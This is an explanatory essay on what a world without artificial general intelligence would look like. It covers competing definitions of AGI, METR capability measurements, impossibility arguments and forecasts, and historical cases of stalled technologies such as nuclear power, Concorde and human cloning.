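# A world in which artificial general intelligence is never built

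## What "never built" means and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do practically all the cognitive work people can, at least as well as a skilled person and without routine human help. Several large companies are trying to build it, and most writing about AGI is about what will happen once they succeed. If nobody ever builds it, the questions include how far existing AI would spread, how fast incomes would grow over decades and centuries, what people could still invent and agree on, which catastrophic risks would remain, and whether humanity would have lost something.

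### What counts as AGI

"Practically all" excludes from AGI a system that proves theorems but cannot run a research programme, and "without routine human help" excludes one that needs a person to check every step. A world without AGI could therefore still contain machines that beat every human at mathematics or programming, as long as people had to do the rest of the work. AI that extends what people can do without replacing them in general is called tool AI.

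Other definitions set different requirements. An early one, from 1997 writing on international security, required machines usable almost anywhere that industry or armed forces would otherwise need human intelligence, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic usefulness, and "most" is a much weaker requirement than "practically all".

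Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their standard from psychology instead. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten abilities, weighted them equally, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both got zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the score measures cognitive ability and does not predict automation, so a system with full marks might still be unable to replace most workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

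In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI less strictly, as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Even so, they judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are "not yet general enough". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defined it more strictly, as the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, among others, because human cognition is not really general either. This is a fair point about intelligence, but it matters less for economics, because employers will keep needing people as long as machines cannot do what people do, however uneven human abilities are.

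On the loosest definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued this in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality is separate from skill, so the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They argue, according to Johnson's article for the university, that current models already pass the tests by which we credit people with general intelligence, and that a machine shouldn't have to master every field because no individual human does.

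In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, connects the remark with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and no generally accepted test exists.

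Much of this dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. The San Diego scholars can be right that language models have it in the sense that individual people do, even if no company could hand all its desk work to those models. But in that looser sense AGI would already exist, so asking about a world without it makes sense only in the stricter sense.

### Stall, delay and non-achievement

People who doubt that AGI is coming may mean different things. A stall is a period in which the abilities of the best AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop. A long delay means that AGI arrives decades or centuries later than its builders expect, with or without a stall on the way. Non-achievement means that AGI never arrives.

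AI research has been through lean periods before. Musser describes the "AI winter" of the 1990s as a low point in a long cycle of boom and bust, and research recovered from it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, but it could equally plausibly continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Even a plateau would not show that AGI will never be built, because progress could later resume.

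Nothing could show by any particular date that AGI will never be built. Someone in 2100 who saw no AGI would not know whether it was late or permanently out of reach. The difference would hardly matter during that person's lifetime, since wages and medicine would be the same either way. But it matters a great deal for growth over many centuries, the total risk humanity runs, and any judgment about what humanity has missed. Evidence about stalls in AI progress therefore helps us predict the next few decades, but is only weak evidence about whether AGI will ever be built.

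AGI could also remain unbuilt without AI progress stalling, if AI kept improving indefinitely at tasks where a computer can check the answer but never acquired the judgment that other work requires.

### Four routes to never

A technical limit might prevent AGI from ever being built. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, calls this the upper-bound scenario, in which machines remain below human level and never learn to operate without human instructions. He finds nothing in physics that rules out a machine that computes as much as a brain does, so the obstacle would have to be design or cost.

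The inputs might also run out. Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as possible bottlenecks, and money is an obvious third. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by more than 9,000, which no economy could pay for. Spending growth must therefore slow, and it is unclear whether better chips and algorithms would then be enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

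Governments might ban AGI. The ban would have to hold indefinitely in every country able to build AGI, because a single lapse could mean that AGI was only delayed.

A civilisational catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic, might destroy the industry on which AI research depends. This would permanently prevent AGI only if the survivors never rebuilt that industry, or if nobody survived.

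What a world without AGI looks like depends on the route that led to it. A ban would leave the knowledge, the chips and any legal models in place, so tool AI could keep spreading while governments policed something that many people knew how to attempt. A technical limit would need no enforcement, and researchers would presumably keep trying. If investors gave up, existing data centres would run for some years, with fewer replacements as the hardware aged. A collapse would remove power stations and chip factories, and perhaps the people who knew how to run them, so AI would become less capable. Comparing incomes after a collapse with incomes under AGI would therefore mostly measure the damage from the catastrophe, not the effect of lacking AGI. People who write about "the world without AGI" without specifying a route usually assume that civilisation has survived.

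### What AI can do in December 2026

AI progress is not stalling. The best-known evidence comes from METR, which times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent, so it measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

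*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, about a tenfold increase each year.

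AI research has sped up. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, another leading AI company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the gain to AI doing AI research, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

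None of this shows where a ceiling might be. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that fitting an S-shaped curve to the early part alone can give very different ceilings from almost identical data.

A horizon of a week also does not mean that AI can do a week of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can score, and the people it times start with little background knowledge, as a new hire would. Most jobs involve other people, a lot of background knowledge, and results that no program can score. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people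 at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Results on paid work are similar. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's product is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from around mid-2026, reports that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects. Less than a year earlier, the best result was 2.5 percent. The models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, so a time horizon measured on software does not carry over to this kind of work.

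Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. By the strict definition, then, AGI does not exist in December 2026, though AI is quickly getting closer on most available measures.

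### Why the date of a freeze matters

If AI's abilities stopped improving for good, the result would depend heavily on when. If progress had stopped in 2023, the world would have had GPT-4, a fluent writing assistant with a great deal of general knowledge that scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, of vision and of hearing. If it stopped today, the world would keep agents that can translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, an example from Genewein and colleagues, who also list several new mathematical proofs. Economists' estimates from 2023 and 2024 of what AI would do "even if it stopped improving" therefore describe a much weaker technology than today's.

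Even if AI's abilities stopped improving, its effects could keep changing. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into everyday use, takes years, and prices can fall throughout. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They allow that the true decline may be slower. It would also depend on why AGI was never built. The estimate fits best if AGI proved technically out of reach while chipmaking continued as usual. It fits poorly if investors abandoned the industry or a ban restricted chips, and it would not hold after a collapse.

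### Growth and how economists measure it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per person is that value divided by the population, and is a rough measure of average income. It leaves out unpaid work, leisure and most of the value of living longer, so it would understate the benefit of a technology that might cure diseases.

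Output grows when a country has more workers or more capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. It also grows when the same workers and capital produce more than before, usually because somebody has found a better way of doing things. Output per combined unit of labour and capital is total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual measure of technological progress. They have no way to observe it directly, so they work it out as a remainder:

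growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder, so it also picks up measurement errors and changes that have little to do with technology, such as better management. AGI would upset this accounting, because software that did all cognitive work would in effect be labour that its owners could copy at will. Without AGI, the supply of labour depends on the number of people, and lasting growth in income per person depends mainly on the ideas those people find with the tools they have.

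Small differences in growth rates become large over time because each year's growth builds on the growth of earlier years. An income that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows by 1 percent takes about 70. If two countries start out equally rich and grow at these rates, the faster-growing one will be about twice as rich as the other after 70 years and four times as rich after 140.

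## Arguments and forecasts about whether AGI could stay unbuilt

A few researchers have argued that AGI is impossible in principle. Many more people have estimated how likely it is to arrive by some date. A sound proof of impossibility would show that AGI will never be built, whereas a forecast for 2043 or 2100 doesn't cover what happens after that date.

### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

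Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, and the samples come from a probability distribution called D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks acceptable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, then program A succeeds when

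probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

The other conditions also favour the engineer. The data contain no errors or bias. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and needs only a small chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues also guarantee that a suitable program exists.

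Their proof works by contradiction and relies on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara about a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must determine which of two cases holds: either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara showed that this is intractable, meaning that no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of n. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it kept failing, the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast learning method can exist.

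Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D means human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn all such distributions. Human behaviour is just one of them, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on others, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random.

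Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. If D stood for the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition, the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify them, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Repairing it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn. It may not be enough to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results nobody can learn to predict. People have little working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. Guerzhoy does not claim to show that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

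Evolution poses another difficulty. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes that arguments of this type assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is unproven. If no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level user of language, then humans were exponentially unlikely to appear on Earth. Someone could reply that we would not be here to ask if they hadn't, but accepting such an unlikely event is a lot to ask to save the argument. Evolution took billions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon, but it does make "never" hard to defend on these grounds.

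Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, whereas AGI has to do the work people do. A program can fix a bug or prove a theorem in a way that no person would.

Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that AI performance "cannot scale up" to situations of human complexity, and predicted that systems built in the next few decades would be "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations. They applied this to single capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving as well as to whole minds. Results from 2026 contradict that prediction for mathematics and software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In one of several examples from Genewein and colleagues, another OpenAI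 system found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that rigorous tests would keep exposing differences between AI and people. That prediction has held up better, since the best models still fail at most freelance projects.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, apply complexity theory to mathematics and argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult, and that AI's successes up to then did not count against this. The proof of a famous conjecture doesn't refute them either, because a problem can be intractable in general while many particular cases are manageable. But human mathematicians face the same general difficulty, so it is no reason to expect machines to remain behind them.

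### Can anyone model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it when looking for the best technical book against the idea of imminent, world-ending AI. Smith said that overcoming the barriers to AGI would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022).

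Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning. They argue that the human brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer a machine with human intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, they conclude, so nobody can build AGI.

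Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematical models fail for complex systems, mainly because averaging over such a system's behaviour loses information about it and because what the system does next depends on much more than its last step or two. They conclude that no statistical model will fit the data.

The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport, who works on AI, distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. Aircraft designers, similarly, did not need to copy feathers. Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for unknown types. They ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that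 reliable, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

Events have tested two of Landgrebe and Smith's claims. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and it has no mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that machines could not acquire it because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Companies have since trained models on samples of text, and these models converse fluently, write working software and produce new mathematics.

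In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core of their argument and apply it to large language models. *Show Notes for Episode 3* of a podcast summarises Landgrebe's answer as saying that these models absorb surface regularities and write persuasively without grasping meaning in open contexts. This could be true, but it shifts the argument from what machines can do to what they understand. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator cares about the translation. If the claim is that models will always fail in open contexts, it is testable, and the failures on freelance work are some evidence for it, though those failures have been shrinking.

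### A ceiling that nobody has located

In Takahashi's upper-bound scenario, machines stay below human level. He does not argue that this will happen, but asks what would have to be true for it to happen. Engineers would have to be unable to design human-level versatility at a realistic cost, and also unable to design a simpler machine that could improve its own structure until it reached that level. The second route depends on whether an intelligent system splits into modules that can be improved separately. If it doesn't, every change affects everything else, and the search for improvements becomes enormously larger. Takahashi wrote in 2018 that nobody had tested this.

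Takahashi's estimate of the physical limits leaves a lot of room for computers to become more efficient. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. From this he estimates that one arithmetic operation on a conventional computer takes at least roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Real chips are thousands of times less efficient than that. He credits the brain with about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a machine working at the physical limit could match it on a hundredth of a watt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain's rate much higher, at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. On Takahashi's minimum, matching that would take between 100 and 1,000 watts, about the power of a household appliance.

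One of his markers for the upper bound was that machines would never learn to act without step-by-step human instructions. That looks doubtful for software, where agents complete a week's worth of programming, but it may still be right for work with less clearly defined goals.

### Data, chips, power and money

AI progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Physical limits prevent it from growing at that rate for much longer. AGI could therefore stay unbuilt if growth slows before AGI arrives and slower growth is not enough to reach it.

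Text is the input with the clearest forecast of when it will run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human writing later this decade. Developers can also train models on simulations, records of user interactions and the models' own checked answers. Training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse, but selecting the good answers helps. This works best where a computer can tell which answers are good. For legal judgment or the choice of a research topic, it can't, so developers lack a cheap and reliable signal to train on. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and have no solution to it. It seems to be the most plausible reason AI could remain very capable and still fall short of AGI.

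In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data would each allow by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, but it still allowed a run about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4. The chip limit was four to five times as high as the power limit, and the data limit was about ten times as high. They therefore expected that training runs could keep growing at the usual pace until 2030, and that power would be the first constraint after that.

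Chips might matter more in the long run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged in 2023 that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. If they are right, better software would have to make up the remaining factor of about 1,000. Genewein and colleagues add that chips can spend more time moving data than computing with it, which wastes part of any added computing power.

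If spending on AI hardware started at 1 percent of world output and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, money would run short within about five years. Revenue has kept up so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This makes an early loss of funding less likely, but revenue also cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

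If spending stopped growing, however, progress would slow but continue. Genewein and colleagues break the annual growth of effective computing power into a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, which together multiply it about elevenfold. With flat spending, it would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Gains that now take ten years would take about sixteen, provided that algorithms kept improving as fast with fewer new chips to experiment on. The limits on inputs would prevent AGI altogether only if hardware and algorithms also stopped improving, or if AGI needed something that more computing power can't supply.

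Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the current method of training a large network on human data, refining it and then freezing it will not reach AGI on its own. Among other things, the method lacks a way for the network to keep learning after training. They expect researchers to add the missing parts gradually, but can't rule out a fundamental obstacle.

### Progress has sped up as the limits approach

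METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens the argument from all these limits. If some input ran short in four years, developers would by then have made as much progress as in eight years at the old pace. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with research, so part of it comes from better use of existing chips, which eases the hardware shortage.

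In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail, and noted that its own earlier research had found people poorly calibrated when answering such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

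The November estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so we can infer little from it about work for which nobody has a good training signal. It is strong evidence that progress will not stall soon, but it gives little indication of whether there is a permanent ceiling.

People have extrapolated acceleration before and been badly wrong. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling time of coal extraction. He extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

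### "Never" is a much stronger claim than "not this century"

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological research effectively stops. He called this the technological completion conjecture. Takahashi starts from a similar assumption, that people will build anything physics allows if they invest enough resources.

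The conjecture has no time limit, so it could be true even if AGI took another 5,000 years. Bostrom acknowledged that it could also be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. People might also continue research forever without developing one particular technology, for example if AGI were permanently banned while other research went on. A catastrophe that ended all research would not contradict the conjecture, which applies only if research continues.

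The probability that AGI is never built depends on how the chance of somebody building it changes over time. If that chance is 5 percent in every decade, there is a 68 percent probability that nobody has built AGI by 2100. The probability that nobody has built it after a thousand years is only 0.6 percent, and it continues to fall towards zero. If the chance is instead 5 percent in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the probability that AGI is never built is about 90 percent.

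For AGI to stay unbuilt, the chance of building it in any given period has to be zero, or shrink quickly enough that the total chance over all future periods stays small. A true impossibility, a ban that became more secure with time, or a permanent industrial collapse would meet this condition. Ordinary difficulty and lost funding would not, because later generations could try again with better tools. AI research has recovered from slumps in progress and funding before.

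The opposite claim also needs more support than it usually gets. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who call a radical transformation by AI inevitable, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from those who call it only likely. They put Bostrom in the second group because he considered both continued technological progress and the feasibility of superintelligence probable, but not guaranteed in advance.

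### What forecasters expect

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave one of the lowest estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 that anyone has defended in detail. They wrote for a 2023 contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put that chance at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train for "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen for AGI to exist by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

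| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
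| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer. Ten steps at 80 percent each leave only 11 percent, so estimates that are slightly too low at every step greatly reduce the product. Splitting a step in two and slightly underestimating both halves reduces it further.

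Multiplying probabilities also goes wrong when people forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. The chance of cheap robots, for example, must be the chance in a world that already has human-level algorithms, which could help design them. People tend to picture today's world and give too low an estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and they did raise their estimates for some steps well above what they would otherwise have been. Whether they raised them enough is a matter of judgment.

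A list of conditions may also include some that aren't necessary. Artificial general intelligence, if defined as the ability to do cognitive work, needs no robots, and it could exist while being expensive and scarce. Without the conditions on robots, running costs and mass production, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 9 percent. Much of the gap between 0.4 percent and the judges' range therefore comes from the strict definition. None of this supports the claim that AGI will never be built, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that it is possible and likely, with much better odds after 2043.

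The largest survey of researchers from the same period also shows how much the answers depend on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50 percent date was 2116. The two 50 percent dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is just a collection of tasks. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 13 years later for tasks and 48 years later for occupations.

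These answers date from October 2023, before most of the progress that now makes AGI seem near, so the dates deserve little weight. How the survey handled "never" is more informative. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out a collapse. They then fitted each person's answers with a type of curve that always eventually reaches 100 percent. A researcher who thought AGI impossible could give a date far in the future, but the method still treated that opinion as a forecast that AGI would arrive very late.

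## Past technologies that stalled or were given up

Forecasts rarely extend to "never", but history contains technologies that people could have had and did without. These cases offer evidence about how often a feasible and valuable technology stays unbuilt, and how society fares without it. They are only partial precedents, because in most of them people built the technology before limiting or abandoning it.

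### Nuclear power after the 1970s

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts.

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 commercial reactors in all, according to the official notes *Pending Actions on Nuclear Generating Units*. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* lists 177 construction permits, none issued after 1979, and 132 full-power operating licences. About half of the reactors ordered therefore never got a full-power licence. The number of operable reactors peaked at 112 in 1990.

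Nuclear construction in the United States began to decline before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame. By September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors because demand for electricity had dropped and inflation made it hard to raise capital, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1983 the industry had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 percent of the capacity ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled projects, according to the trade magazine POWER. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* cites a study of 117 privately owned plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Almost all of them went well over budget, and their owners cancelled 48.

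Sources disagree about how much regulators contributed to nuclear power's stall in the United States. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building a plant there to safety oversight. The World Nuclear Association is an industry body with reason to blame regulators, but its *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and construction delays. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined fifty years of American data. According to MIT News, it found that safety rules explained only some of the excess cost, and that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. Cost seems to have stopped nuclear power, and regulation seems to have been one of several things that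 raised it. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a society can refuse a profitable technology, because by the end reactors were often unprofitable.

Building fewer nuclear plants also slowed invention. AI Impacts notes that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. After that, engineers had fewer chances to learn. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows a design that ran at 7 megawatts in Tennessee in the 1960s.

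Coal supplied most of the electricity that planners had intended reactors to generate. It provided more than half of American electricity through the 1980s and 1990s, before gas gradually displaced it. Some planned reactors needed no replacement because demand grew far less than utilities had expected. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that by restricting nuclear power, countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion in value and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The American economy kept growing despite these serious losses.

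The halt was neither global nor permanent. A new reactor, Vogtle 3, started up in Georgia in 2023. A country can also cancel many projects without giving up a technology. According to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity*, China has cancelled more planned capacity than the United States, 192 gigawatts against 172, but has still built more reactors this century than any other country.

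### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, entered service in January 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. The US Congress had ended funding for a rival Boeing airliner in 1971, after campaigns about its noise and cost, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Oil prices soared later that year, which hurt Concorde's prospects because it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Most airlines with options to buy Concorde gave them up. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service, with Air France and British Airways, and both airlines retired them in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people.

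Law, protest and cost all helped end supersonic passenger flight. Cost probably mattered most, since no airline has replaced Concorde even on the ocean routes where supersonic flight remained legal.

The gap in supersonic passenger service has lasted 23 years, though it may not be permanent. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered the aviation authorities to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land. Air forces never stopped flying supersonic aircraft. Civil aviation grew without getting faster, from about 300 million airline passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, and engineers put their effort into fuel economy, range and safety.

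### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the technology magazine *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as the future over the next five years. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine's June 1997 issue that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". Nearly thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person.

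Many governments banned human reproductive cloning, including Britain's in 2001, and the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in a non-binding declaration in 2005. But the United States never passed a federal ban, so law can't fully explain why human cloning stalled. The method was also wasteful and dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk their careers trying human pregnancies with such a low success rate. Demand was small too, because fertility treatment and donors already helped many infertile couples have children.

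Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists cloning among the economically valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. She may be overstating the temptation, because a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades to find out whether the clones were good at science.

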